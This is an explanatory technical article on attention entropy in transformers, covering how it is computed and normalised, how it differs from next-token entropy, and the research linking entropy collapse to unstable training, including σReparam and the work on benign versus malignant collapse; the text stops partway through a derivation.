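# Attention entropy as a health signal for transformers: collapse in training and dilution at long context

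## What attention entropy measures

Transformers are the neural networks behind most current language models and many image and speech models. Their central operation is attention, in which each piece of the input draws information from other pieces in varying proportions, called attention weights. Attention entropy measures how evenly those weights are spread. It is low when nearly all the weight falls on one piece of the input and high when many pieces share the weight about equally. Computing it requires only the weights, not labels or human judgement, which is part of its appeal as a sign of a model's health.

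Neither low nor high attention entropy is healthy in itself. *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse* (Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues, 2023) found that training tends to become unstable, and sometimes diverges, just when attention entropy falls to near zero, so people who train models worry about low values. With long inputs, they worry about high values, which can look like lost information because irrelevant material may take weight away from the few passages that matter. But a head that correctly focuses on a single word also has low entropy, and a head that is meant to average over a whole document has high entropy when it works properly.

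### From tokens to attention weights

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In an image model, the tokens are small square patches. The network represents each token as a vector, and a stack of layers updates these vectors in turn. Each layer contains several attention heads, which perform the same operation in parallel with different learned parameters. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced this design with eight heads per attention layer. BERT, the language model that Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) examined in *What Does BERT Look At?*, has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 heads in all.

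Inside a head, three learned matrices turn the vector of token *i* into a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The query and the keys determine where the weight goes, and the values are the material that the head passes on. For each pair of positions the head computes a score,

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}},$$

where $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors (64 in the original model). These scores are the attention logits. The square root is there because dot products grow with vector length: if the components are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product has variance $d_k$. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that such large scores would push the next step into a region where gradients nearly vanish and learning stalls.

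That next step is the softmax, which turns the logits into positive weights that sum to 1:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} e^{s_{il}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} a_{ij} v_j.$$

The vector $o_i$ is the head's output at position *i*, a weighted average of the values. The layer joins the outputs of all its heads end to end and multiplies the result by another learned matrix. The *n* weights that one query position assigns in one head form an attention row. In a model that writes text from left to right, a mask sets the logits of all later positions to minus infinity, so their weights are zero. The tenth token can therefore attend to ten positions, including its own, so *n* is 10 for its row.

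The softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same constant to all of them leaves the row of attention weights unchanged, but scaling them changes it. For example, four tokens with logits 4.57, 0, 0 and 0 get weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. Dividing the logits by 2 gives roughly 0.77 for the first token and 0.08 for each of the others. This divisor is called the temperature, and lowering it sharpens attention.

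### The entropy of a row

Since the weights in a row are never negative and sum to 1, the row has the form of a probability distribution, and Shannon's entropy formula applies to it directly. For row *i*,

$$H_i = -\sum_{j=1}^{n} a_{ij} \log a_{ij},$$

with the natural logarithm, so that the unit is the nat, and with zero weights contributing nothing. The minimum is 0, when one token has all the weight. The maximum is log *n*, when every token has weight 1/*n*. The exponential of the entropy is often easier to read than the entropy itself. A row that divides its weight evenly over *k* tokens and ignores the rest has entropy log *k*, so exp(*H*) equals *k*, and for uneven rows exp(*H*) serves as an effective number of attended tokens.

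Attention entropy measures how concentrated attention is, but not which tokens receive it. For the row (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01), the large weight contributes 0.03 nats to the entropy and each small one about 0.05. The total is 0.17 nats, against a maximum of log 4, or 1.39, and the effective number of tokens is 1.18. Moving the 0.97 to the third token only reorders the terms, so the entropy stays the same. If the first token is the name that answers a question and the third is a comma, a head fixed on the name has the same entropy as a head fixed on the comma.

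Two attention heads can have the same entropy but affect a model's predictions very differently. Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, studied TabPFN-2.5, a transformer that predicts values in data tables, on a synthetic task where the answer was *a* times *b* plus *c*. In the first layer, two of the three heads they examined had the same entropy, 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. Disabling the first of these disturbed the predictions about five times as much as disabling any other head at any other layer, while disabling the second had almost no effect. This is one model on one toy problem, but the formula shows that entropy doesn't depend on which positions receive the weight, because rearranging the weights in a row doesn't change the sum.

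Entropy also does not measure how far attention reaches. *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol* (2026) pairs it with a separate measure of attention distance across an image, because a head can attend only to neighbouring patches and still spread its weight evenly over them. In *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that, in a language model trained on mathematical reasoning, the tokens with the most concentrated attention could attend to slightly more distant positions than the others, since their attention was focused on a few important places in a long text.

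The formula also omits the value vectors. A token can receive a third of the attention weight and still add almost nothing to the output if its value vector is close to zero. *Contribution Weights* (2026) replaces the attention weights with ones that also reflect how well each token's value vector aligns with the head's output. In LLaMA-8B, this lowered average entropy from 2.61 to 2.27. Both figures exclude the first token, which receives so much attention regardless of its content that including it lowers the 2.61 to 1.21.

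*Query-Oblivious Coresets for Softmax Attention* (2026) counts effective tokens with a different measure, the participation ratio, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights. On the four-token row it gives 1.06, close to the 1.18 from entropy. The two measures can differ widely on longer rows. Suppose one token holds half the weight and 1,000 others share the remaining half equally. The participation ratio is about 4, while exp(*H*) is 63. Both measures are valid, but entropy is far more sensitive to the long tail of tiny weights found in long inputs.

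### Raw, normalised and restricted versions

The formula above gives raw entropy. Li and colleagues also describe three variants, and the same 1,001-token row shows how much the measures can differ.

| Version | What goes into it | Range | Value for the example row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | All *n* weights | 0 to log *n* (here 6.91) | 4.15 |
| Normalised | Raw entropy divided by log *n* | 0 to 1 | 0.60 |
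| Top-*k*, with *k* = 10 | The ten largest weights, rescaled to sum to 1 | 0 to log 10 (2.30) | 0.07 |
| Fixed-position | Weights on the first 256 positions, rescaled to sum to 1 | 0 to log 256 (5.55) | 1.63 if the heavy token is among them, 5.55 if it is not |

Researchers usually normalise entropy because its maximum rises with context length. In a left-to-right model, the maximum rises even within one text, from 2.30 nats at the tenth token to 9.21 at the ten-thousandth. *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* (2025) therefore divides each token's entropy by the maximum for the number of positions visible to it. But a head that always divides its weight evenly over ten tokens then has a normalised entropy of 0.5 when 100 tokens are visible and 0.25 when 10,000 are, although its behaviour has not changed. Conversely, a constant normalised entropy of 0.5 means 10 effective tokens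 out of 100 but 100 out of 10,000. A fall in normalised entropy as a document gets longer therefore does not prove that attention is getting sharper.

The restricted versions avoid a maximum that changes with context length, but both have drawbacks. Top-*k* entropy discards the tail, where the lost weight may have gone. Fixed-position entropy always covers the same keys, so unlike full entropy it depends on where the weight falls. In the example, it more than triples when the heavy token lies outside the window. For some purposes, the choice of definition matters little. Li and colleagues ranked the tokens within each response by normalised entropy, and the high and low groups remained separate under the other three definitions. Comparing absolute values across contexts of different length is much riskier.

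### What averages hide

A single 128-token input to BERT produces 18,432 attention rows, so published entropy figures are nearly always averages. Zhai and colleagues began by monitoring entropy averaged over all query positions, heads and examples. This average is useful for detecting a failure of the whole network, but it can miss a local one. If one of 144 heads drops from 3 nats to zero, the average over heads falls by 0.02 nats.

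Attention entropy varies widely between heads in ordinary operation. In BERT's lower layers, Clark and colleagues found heads that typically put at most 10% of their weight on any single word, so their output was roughly an average of the whole sentence. Four other heads put more than half of their weight on the previous token. Entropy also varies between query positions. BERT adds a marker token at the start of each text and uses its final vector to judge whether two passages belong together. In most layers, the entropy of that token's attention was close to the average over all positions. In the last layer it reached 3.89 nats, equivalent to equal weight on about 49 tokens in segments of at most 128, which an average over positions would hide.

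Attention entropy averaged over layers can differ from the entropy of every individual layer. In *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks*, Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues (2026) found that one model's entropy on selected grid puzzles was 5.5 to 6 nats in the earliest layers, then fell rapidly to between 2 and 3.

The result also depends on whether entropy is computed before or after averaging. Suppose each of 32 heads puts all its weight on a different token. Every head has zero entropy, so the average of their entropies is also zero. But averaging the 32 attention rows first gives an even spread over 32 tokens, which has an entropy of 3.47 nats. Because entropy is a concave function, averaging rows first can never lower the result. Gupta and colleagues computed entropy for each sample before averaging. Li and colleagues averaged the heads of a layer first,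 so their figure measures how widely the heads spread their weight as a group, and it can be high even when every head is sharp.

*Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition* (2024) uses another convention, averaging over positions and heads and then summing over layers, so a deeper model scores higher even if its heads behave identically. Readers therefore can't compare figures in nats from different papers without knowing how each was calculated. The same problem can occur within a paper. Nishat and colleagues measured two of their three models over the whole prompt and the third over the test grid only, and point out that the maximum possible entropy differs.

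### The other entropy: next-token uncertainty

A language model also applies a softmax at its output, using the final vector at the current position to assign each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The entropy of this distribution has the same formula as attention entropy, except that the sum runs over vocabulary entries instead of input positions. It measures the uncertainty of the model's next-token prediction. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) uses the term "policy entropy" for the average of this entropy over the tokens of many responses.

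Attention entropy and the entropy of the model's next-token prediction are only weakly related in practice. Li and colleagues found a correlation of −0.19 across 97,995 generated tokens, so each accounts for less than 4% of the variance in the other. A model may be unsure of the next step in a proof while attending to only two premises, or certain of a connecting phrase while attending to the whole argument.

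Li and colleagues also found that attention entropy differs from next-token entropy in a way that matters for learning. They trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics several times, changing which tokens it was updated on. The model averaged 34.39 on four benchmarks when updated on all tokens and 34.35 when updated on only the 20% with the highest next-token entropy. When it was updated on only the 20% with the highest attention entropy, the average was 22.10, because five of eight runs broke down.

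Research on attention and research on reinforcement learning use the phrase "entropy collapse" for different things. The collapse that Zhai and colleagues described occurs in the attention rows and shows up as a loss that oscillates or diverges. In reinforcement learning, where a model generates answers and training reinforces the rewarded ones, the phrase refers to next-token entropy, which falls as probability concentrates on previously rewarded choices and the model stops trying alternatives. *What Broke & Why* (2026) records a search agent whose next-token entropy fell in this way from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps. Those numbers don't measure the agent's attention.

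## Entropy collapse and unstable training

At each step of training a transformer, an optimiser computes the gradient, which gives the direction to move each parameter to reduce the loss (the model's error on its training data). It then moves the parameters a short distance set by the learning rate. The loss usually falls, but sometimes it oscillates or diverges, growing without limit.

In March 2023, Zhai and colleagues at Apple introduced the term entropy collapse for a fall of attention entropy to near zero. They presented the work at the International Conference on Machine Learning later that year. They gave good evidence that collapse and instability occur together but weaker evidence that one causes the other, as they acknowledged in their conclusion.

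### Where collapse and instability occurred together

The first example was a Vision Transformer, a model that sorts photographs into categories. With standard settings, its loss oscillated early in training, and its attention entropy dipped sharply at the same moments. When Zhai and colleagues raised the learning rate from 0.0005 to 0.001, entropy fell to near zero and training diverged. Similarly, a 36-layer speech recogniser trained well at a learning rate of 0.5, but at 1 its entropy collapsed and its loss grew.

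A higher learning rate affects every part of a network, so these two cases are weak evidence about attention in particular. The translation experiments make a cleaner comparison, because Zhai and colleagues trained the same model, with 18 encoder and 18 decoder layers, three times and changed only the random seed. One run diverged and its entropy collapsed, while entropy did not collapse in a stable run. But a model of a different design, with 50 encoder and 50 decoder layers, went through a small collapse and still converged, so low entropy is sometimes harmless.

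Some runs failed for reasons other than entropy collapse. Zhai and colleagues found two kinds of instability in a vision model trained on unlabelled images. One began with very large gradients in the first layers, and freezing the layer that turns image patches into vectors prevented it. The other came with entropy collapse and a growing spectral norm (the most a matrix can stretch a vector) in the attention weights, and freezing that layer did not help. In very deep translation models, gradients shrank almost to nothing. Many layers stopped learning, so their entropy hardly changed, although it did collapse in some deep layers. Monitoring only for falling entropy would miss the large gradients in the first layers of the vision model and many of the translation layers that had stopped learning.

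Entropy collapse also differs from rank collapse, in which the vectors for different tokens become nearly the same. Rank collapse tends to make the gradients of the queries and keys vanish, while entropy collapse tends to come with large gradients. Giorlandino and Goldt (2025), in *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them*, attribute both to badly chosen starting weights, so a network can be in either state before training begins.

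Zhai and colleagues trained one language model, a 32-layer network, on Wikipedia text and saw neither instability nor entropy collapse. They suspected that masking later positions made collapse less likely. Masking does not prevent collapse, however. In *Variance Sensitivity Induces Attention Entropy Collapse in Transformers*, Hong and Lee (2025) trained two models that mask later positions, a LLaMA model with 1 billion parameters and GPT-2 Large, with 774 million. Entropy fell in both while gradients grew.

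### How large logits make collapse possible

Zhai and colleagues also proved how low the entropy of an attention row can go when its logits have a limited size. They measure the size of a row by its length as a vector, the square root of the sum of its squared logits. If *X* is the matrix of token vectors and $W_K$ and $W_Q$ are the key and query matrices, this length can't exceed

$$B = \lVert W_K W_Q^\top \rVert_2 \, \lVert X X^\top \rVert_2,$$

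where the double bars denote spectral norms. For a row over *n* tokens, the entropy then satisfies

$$H_i \ge \log\bigl(1+(n-1)\beta\bigr) + \frac{B\sqrt{n(n-1)}\,\beta}{1+(n-1)\beta}, \qquad \beta = e^{-B\sqrt{n/(n-1)}}.$$

In the proof, the lowest-entropy row of logits with Euclidean norm *B* has one high logit, and all the others are equal and slightly below zero. With 1,000 tokens and *B* = 10, the high logit is 9.995 and the other 999 are about −0.01. The gap is 10.005, so each of the others gets $e^{-10.005}$, or 0.000045, times the weight of the top token. Together they get 0.045 times its weight, which leaves the top token with 96% of the total.

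For 1,000 tokens, where the maximum entropy is 6.91 nats, the limit falls very quickly as *B* grows:

| Bound on logit size, *B* | Lowest possible entropy (nats) | Effective number of tokens | Weight on the top token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.40 | about 600 | 13% |
| 10 | 0.48 | 1.6 | 96% |
| 15 | 0.005 | 1.005 | 99.97% |

When the bound *B* is 5, even the sharpest possible row spreads its attention over many tokens, but at 15 a row can put nearly all of it on one. Tripling the bound therefore takes the lowest possible entropy from near the maximum to almost zero, which is why Zhai and colleagues expected entropy to collapse suddenly when the weights grow unchecked.

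Large logits make collapse possible but don't guarantee it. A row of Euclidean length 15 can consist of 1,000 equal logits of 0.47, and its entropy is then 6.91 nats, the maximum. Collapse depends on how far one logit stands above the others. *Learning Less Is More* (2026) shows that for one of *N* tokens to hold at least 1 − ε of the weight, the gap between the largest and smallest logits must be at least log((*N* − 1)(1 − ε)/ε). To put 99% on one token out of 1,000, the gap must be at least 11.5. A gap that large isn't sufficient either, because the weights are still almost even if one logit is 11.5 below 999 equal ones.

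The theorem is also very loose for realistic networks. Suppose 1,000 token vectors have 768 components each, normalised to a variance of 1. Their squared lengths add up to 768,000, spread over at most 768 directions, so the spectral norm of $XX^\top$ is at least 1,000. Even if the combined query-key matrix has a spectral norm of only 0.1, *B* is at least 100, or 12.5 after the usual division by 8 for 64-component queries and keys. The guaranteed minimum entropy is then at most 0.05 nats, even if the head attends almost evenly. The theorem explains why growing weights make collapse possible, but we can't use it to predict which heads will collapse or when.

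### Lowering the temperature during training

Zhai and colleagues tested whether low attention entropy causes instability by lowering the entropy in a Vision Transformer that was training well. The model was on a 100-epoch schedule (an epoch is one pass through the training images). At a chosen epoch, they cut the temperature in every layer from 1 to 0.1, which immediately made every logit ten times larger.

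The result depended on the timing of the cut. After a cut at epoch 10, during warmup (the opening phase in which the learning rate gradually rises), entropy in the first layer dropped to near zero and training became unstable. The same cut at epoch 50 lowered entropy less, and the model recovered, although its final accuracy was lower than that of an undisturbed run. The model also recovered from cuts at epochs 30 and 80.

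Zhai and colleagues then kept the intervention at epoch 10 and varied its strength. Temperatures below 0.15 caused collapse and instability, while temperatures from 0.16 up to 1 caused at most a moderate dip in entropy, followed by recovery. This sharp cut-off suggests a threshold in the training process. A temperature of 0.16 can't be assumed safe for other models, because their logits may already be several times larger or smaller.

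They also raised the temperature to 100 to check whether any sudden change would destabilize training. Entropy rose and accuracy dropped, but training stayed stable and the model recovered. So the instability depended on the direction of the change, not just its suddenness.

### Loss sharpness and the stability threshold

Zhai and colleagues explained these results through the curvature of the loss. In the simplest case, a model has one parameter *x* and its loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}hx^2$, where *h* is the curvature. The gradient is *hx*, so a step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η changes *x* to

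$$x - \eta h x = (1-\eta h)\,x.$$

With a curvature *h* of 10 and a learning rate η of 0.1, one step lands exactly on the minimum. With a learning rate of 0.25, each step multiplies the parameter *x* by −1.5, so it jumps across the minimum and lands farther away each time. Steps shrink *x* only while *h* is below 2/η.

A network has millions of parameters, and its curvature is a matrix of second derivatives called the Hessian. Its largest eigenvalue in magnitude, the loss sharpness, measures how steeply the loss bends in its most curved direction. Vision Transformers usually train with AdamW, a form of the Adam optimiser, which averages gradients over recent steps. With the usual averaging setting of $\beta_1 = 0.9$, the threshold is

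$$\frac{2+2\beta_1}{(1-\beta_1)\,\eta} = \frac{38}{\eta}.$$

Doubling the learning rate from 0.0005 to 0.001 halves the curvature that training can tolerate, from 76,000 to 38,000.

At the end of each epoch, Zhai and colleagues estimated the five largest eigenvalues from 32,768 training images. After the cut at epoch 10, sharpness rose above the threshold of 38/η, even though the learning rate had not yet peaked and the threshold was higher than it would be later. After the cut at epoch 50, sharpness stayed below the threshold. These results fit the observed instability and recovery well.

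Zhai and colleagues plot the sharpness of the raw Hessian against the threshold 38/η, but *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022), where the threshold comes from, applies it to preconditioned sharpness. Adam divides the step for each parameter by a running estimate of how large that parameter's gradient usually is. Preconditioned sharpness is the curvature after the same division, and it is the curvature that matters for stability. If gradients are typically about 0.01, a raw sharpness of 1,000 becomes a preconditioned sharpness of about 100,000, which is over the limit of 38,000 at a learning rate of 0.001. Whether raw sharpness is above or below the threshold therefore doesn't establish whether training is stable.

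Cohen and colleagues also found that training can reach the threshold without diverging. When they trained networks with Adam on the full dataset at every step, preconditioned sharpness typically climbed to about 38/η and stayed there, while raw sharpness usually kept rising. The simple calculation predicts runaway growth because it assumes constant curvature, but the curvature of a real loss changes as the parameters move. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) also uses preconditioned curvature to analyse sudden jumps in the loss. The jump in raw sharpness after the early temperature cut still shows that the loss became much more curved, but the point where it crossed the plotted line is much less informative.

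### How σReparam limits the weights

The remedy that Zhai and colleagues proposed, σReparam, controls the spectral norms of weight matrices. It replaces each matrix *W* with

$$\widehat{W} = \frac{\gamma}{\sigma(W)}\,W,$$

where σ(*W*) is the spectral norm of *W* and γ is a single learned number that starts at 1. Dividing by σ(*W*) gives the matrix a spectral norm of exactly 1, and multiplying by γ then sets the norm to γ.

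Computing the exact spectral norm at every step would be slow, so the method keeps a running estimate:

1. It stores two vectors of length 1, *u* and *v*, which start out random.
2. At each training step, it multiplies *v* by *W* and rescales the result to length 1, which gives the new *u*.
3. It multiplies *u* by the transpose of *W* and rescales again, which gives the new *v*.
4. It estimates σ(*W*) as $u^\top W v$, and the layer uses $\widehat{W}$ in place of *W*.

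The optimiser still adjusts both *W* and γ. If an update doubles every entry of *W*, σ(*W*) also doubles and the layer behaves as before. The layer's overall strength can change only through γ. After training, one can compute $\widehat{W}$ once and store it, so the finished model runs at normal speed.

Adam gives every entry of a matrix a step of roughly similar size, and in a large matrix those steps add up. Zhai and colleagues proved that the spectral norm of an idealised Adam update to a *w*-by-*w* matrix has a lower limit that grows with the square root of *w*. If the noise in each gradient entry is as large as the entry's average, the update to a matrix with 1,024 rows and columns has a spectral norm of at least about 23 times the learning rate. A comparable update to γ, a single number, is no larger than the learning rate. With σReparam, the spectral norm of a wide layer's weights therefore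 grows much more slowly.

Zhai and colleagues trained image classifiers with every combination of two learning rates, two batch sizes (the number of images per step), and warmup on or off. Without σReparam, seven of the eight combinations diverged, all except the default settings. With it, all eight converged, at an average accuracy of 81.4%.

The learned γ is needed for good accuracy. When Zhai and colleagues fixed it at 1, which is ordinary spectral normalisation, training was stable but accuracy reached only 69.8%, against 82.2% for their best σReparam model of the same size. This is apparently because the spectral norms of the layers must be able to grow somewhat during training.

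The translation results also show a drawback. The table gives the number of failed runs out of three and the BLEU score on test sentences, which measures overlap with human translations. Post-LN is a standard design that normalises token vectors after each block of a layer, and DeepNorm is a variant for very deep networks.

| Design and layers on each side | Failed runs | Failed runs with σReparam | BLEU | BLEU with σReparam |
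|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-LN, 18 | 1 | 0 | 29.0 | 28.7 |
| Post-LN, 50 | 3 | 0 | – | 28.5 |
| Post-LN, 100 | 3 | 3 | – | – |
| DeepNorm, 50 | 0 | 0 | 29.2 | 28.3 |
| DeepNorm, 100 | 2 | 0 | 29.2 | 28.0 |

σReparam rescued the runs in which entropy collapse was the main trouble, and also the 50-layer post-LN model, whose gradients had vanished. It did not reliably rescue the 100-layer post-LN model, where gradients still vanished unless Zhai and colleagues chose the starting weights carefully. In both DeepNorm models, it scored about one BLEU point below the original runs that had succeeded.

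### Does low entropy cause the instability?

Zhai and colleagues framed the temperature experiment as a causal test: would a stable run have become unstable if entropy had collapsed and nothing else had changed? The difficulty is that something else did change. If a token has weight *p* at temperature τ, a small change in its logit (before the division by τ) changes its weight at a rate of

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{\tau}.$$

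At temperature 1 this rate peaks at 0.25, when *p* is one half. At temperature 0.1 the maximum is 2.5, and even a sharp row with 97% of its weight on one token has a rate of 0.29, higher than any row can reach at temperature 1. *Limitations of Normalization in Attention Mechanism* (2025) likewise states that, in training generally, a lower temperature separates tokens more clearly but makes the weights more sensitive to tiny changes in the logits, so gradients become more volatile.

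Cutting the temperature from 1 to 0.1 therefore lowered entropy, enlarged the logits tenfold and raised the maximum sensitivity of the softmax tenfold. Any of these changes could have destabilised the model. Raising the temperature to 100 rules out the idea that any abrupt change is harmful, but because it moved all three in the opposite direction, it doesn't show which one caused the instability.

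σReparam is no better at isolating entropy. In the image experiments, Zhai and colleagues applied it to every linear layer, including the first one, which turns patches into vectors, and many of those layers play no part in computing attention weights. They also removed the layers that normalise token vectors before each block. The improvement from one successful setting to eight is strong evidence that the whole package works. It is much weaker evidence that it works by keeping entropy up. They do mention trying the method on the query and key matrices, among other combinations, and finding that performance was much the same, but similar performance doesn't show which matrices had caused the divergence.

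*Methods of improving LLM training stability* (Rybakov, Chrzanowski and colleagues, 2024) gives better evidence that queries and keys cause the instability. The NVIDIA team trained a language model with 830 million parameters at increasingly high learning rates. The ordinary model converged at 0.006 and diverged at 0.008. With σReparam it still converged at 0.02, and with normalised queries and keys it converged at 0.04. The outputs of several other layers had also grown in the diverging model, but normalising two of those as well did not improve stability further. The team concluded that the query and key layers were the main reason for divergence. They tracked the size of layer outputs, not entropy, so their results fit an explanation based on large logits at least as well as one based on low entropy.

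Hong and Lee applied σReparam to the query, key and value matrices of a tiny model, but entropy still collapsed and training still became unstable. The model had five attention-only layers, token vectors of three components and inputs of 20 tokens. They scored each method by the average gap between its final loss and its best loss over learning rates from 0.00001 to 10, so lower is better. σReparam scored 2.18, barely better than ordinary attention at 2.30. The model's size may be one reason, because the growth that σReparam restrains depends on the square root of the matrix width, which is only 1.7 for a width of three. σReparam also doesn't guarantee high entropy, because γ can keep growing. The result slightly strengthens the evidence linking collapse to instability, since the two still occurred together when σReparam failed.

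Hong and Lee also propose a mechanism by which collapse could enlarge gradients. They use the Frobenius norm of the attention matrix, which is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. With 768 tokens, this norm is 1 when every row spreads its weight evenly and 27.7 when every row puts all its weight on one token. The norm is one term in an upper limit on how strongly an attention layer's output can respond to its input, so the limit rises as entropy falls, though the actual response may not.

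The softmax also counteracts this mechanism once collapse is complete. In the formula above, *p*(1 − *p*) is zero when *p* is 1, so a fully collapsed row barely changes when its logits change slightly. *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* (2026) proves that the sensitivity of a whole row is zero when one token has all the weight, and never exceeds 1/τ. Full collapse should therefore weaken the gradients that reach the queries and keys, even if gradients through the value vectors remain large. The approach to collapse may be more dangerous, when logits are already large but several tokens still share the weight.

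In Hong and Lee's small model, entropy reached zero and the gradient exploded at the same training step. We would expect this if low entropy caused large gradients, but also if growing logits caused both, so the timing doesn't identify the cause. A more direct test would multiply the logits by a constant to sharpen attention in the forward pass, then divide their gradients by the same constant in the backward pass. If training still became unstable, the larger softmax gradients could not be the whole explanation.

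## Why collapse happens, and why some low entropy is harmless

Some transformers train normally even though their attention entropy is close to zero. *Taming Transformer Without Using Learning Rate Warmup* (Qi, He and colleagues, 2025) reports such cases from a comparison of successful and crashed training runs. It argues that entropy has to be read together with the rank of the attention matrix. This matrix has one row of attention weights for each query position in a head, and its rank is the largest number of rows that can be chosen so that none is a linear combination of the others.

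### Two kinds of near-zero entropy

With four tokens, compare the identity matrix *I*, in which each token attends only to itself, with a matrix *C*, in which every token attends only to token 1:

| Attention row | Weights in *I* | Weights in *C* |
|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| Token 2 | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| Token 3 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| Token 4 | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 0, 0) |

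Every row of both matrices has an entropy of 0. But *I* has rank 4, while *C* has rank 1 because its rows are all the same. When every row puts all its weight on one token, the rank is the number of different tokens that receive attention.

Qi and colleagues call collapse benign when attention is sparse but not low-rank, and malignant when it is both sparse and low-rank. They saw matrices close to *I* in some runs that stayed stable, and matrices like *C* in runs that crashed.

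With pattern *I*, each position receives its own value vector, so the head acts as an ordinary linear layer. With pattern *C*, every position receives the value vector of token 1, so the head passes on nothing from the other three tokens.

The same happens to the gradients that flow back through the value vectors. With *I*, each token gets the gradient from its own output, whereas with *C*, token 1 gets the sum of all four gradients and the others get none. In a Vision Transformer with 197 tokens, one token would get the sum of 197 gradients. Qi and colleagues describe malignant collapse as a state in which most positions get no gradient through attention and a few get large, noisy ones.

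Collapse is "benign" only in the sense that training doesn't crash. A head that just copies each token to itself no longer moves information between tokens, and Qi and colleagues expect the model to fit its data less well.

### How the query-key weights produce each kind

Qi and colleagues trace both kinds of collapse to the product of the query and key matrices. Call this product *M*. The logit for query *i* and key *j* is then

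$$s_{ij}=\frac{x_i^\top M x_j}{\sqrt{d_k}},$$

where $x_i$ is the vector of token *i*. The matrix *M* stretches vectors by different amounts in different directions. These amounts are its singular values, $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, and the largest is the spectral norm. In a head with 64-component queries, at most 64 of them are above zero.

Spectral energy concentration, the authors' name for the state behind malignant collapse, means that a few singular values dominate the rest. They measure it with an index:

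$$\mathrm{SEC}(d_k,s)=\frac{\sigma_1^2+\dots+\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_1^2+\dots+\sigma_{d_k}^2}.$$

If all 64 singular values are equal, the top four hold 6.25% of the energy. If four of them are 100 and the other 60 are 1, the top four hold 99.9%. The index does not depend on the scale of *M*, since doubling *M* doubles every singular value and leaves the ratio unchanged. A concentrated *M* with tiny singular values would still give nearly even attention, so collapse also requires large singular values.

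An extreme case shows why concentration leads to a matrix like *C*. Suppose *M* has only one important direction, and the logit for a pair of tokens is 5 times the product of their positions along it. If four tokens sit at 4, 3, 2 and 1, the last one has logits of 20, 15, 10 and 5 and puts 99% of its weight on token 1. The other three rows are even more concentrated on token 1. Moving the last token to −1 makes it attend to itself instead, so two tokens receive attention. With a single direction and large logits, only the tokens at its two ends can receive attention, however long the input is.

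When the energy is spread across many directions, a token's logit with itself can be much larger than its logits with other tokens. Qi and colleagues show this for token vectors with independent random components and an *M* that is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues. On average, a token's logit with itself is the sum of the eigenvalues of *M* divided by $\sqrt{d_k}$, while its logit with any other token is zero. With 64 eigenvalues of 10, the average logit with itself is 80, and logits with other tokens have a standard deviation of only 10, so the softmax output is close to *I*. Putting the same energy into one direction would give a single singular value of 80 and the two-ended pattern above.

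### The proposed chain of causes

The chain that Qi and colleagues propose runs through one layer and into the next:

1. The token vectors entering a layer become similar, so they span only a few directions.
2. The gradient for *M* is a weighted sum of products $x_i x_j^\top$, so it is limited to the same few directions. If the tokens span three directions, the gradient has rank 3 at most.
3. Repeated updates enlarge *M* in those directions, and its energy concentrates there.
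4. The concentrated *M* makes attention sparse and low-rank.
5. Low-rank attention gives the tokens similar outputs, so the next layer also starts with similar vectors.

These steps explain how a collapse could reinforce itself, but the argument has gaps. Step 3 assumes plain gradient descent, whereas Adam rescales each entry separately, which can raise the rank of the update. Step 5 leaves out skip connections, which add a layer's input back to its output and so preserve differences that attention alone would erase. The argument also doesn't explain how the token vectors became similar in the first place.

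The proof behind step 4 assumes that the softmax does not change the rank of the logit matrix much, but sometimes it does. For example, if four tokens lie at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), and each logit is 10 times the dot product of two tokens, the logit matrix has rank 2. Each token's logit with itself is 10 and the other logits in its row are at most 0, so every token puts more than 99.9% of its attention on itself. The attention matrix is then nearly the identity, with rank 4. Concentration in *M* makes malignant collapse more likely, but the outcome also depends on where the tokens lie.

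### Successful and crashed runs

To see what changes before a crash, Qi and colleagues tracked 15 quantities in Vision Transformers and 13 in GPT models, including the spectral norms of the weights and the sizes of activations and gradients. They produced crashes by removing warmup. In a Vision Transformer that crashed, the largest singular value of *M* rose gradually and then jumped to about 300,000 as the loss diverged. In one that trained successfully, it rose to about 16,000 and then fluctuated. For GPT, the figures were about 20,000 in the crashed model and about 60 in the successful one.

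No single threshold for this value could work for both designs, because the crashed GPT's value was close to the healthy Vision Transformer's. The Vision Transformer comparison is also uneven, because the successful model was the large version (307 million parameters) and the crashed one was the base version (86 million).

In the three layers compared, the energy of *M* was spread over all directions in the successful model but concentrated in fewer than ten in the crashed one. The parameters of the normalisation layers, the activations and the gradients also grew very large in crashed runs. These observations show what a crash looks like, but not which change came first.

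### Limiting each update instead of using warmup

Qi and colleagues then tested whether slower growth of the weights would prevent crashes. Their optimiser, AdamW², relies on a case of Weyl's inequality: the spectral norm of a sum is never larger than the sum of the spectral norms. If *W* is a weight matrix, *U* the update that Adam proposes and α the learning rate, then

$$\sigma_1(W-\alpha U)\le\sigma_1(W)+\alpha\,\sigma_1(U).$$

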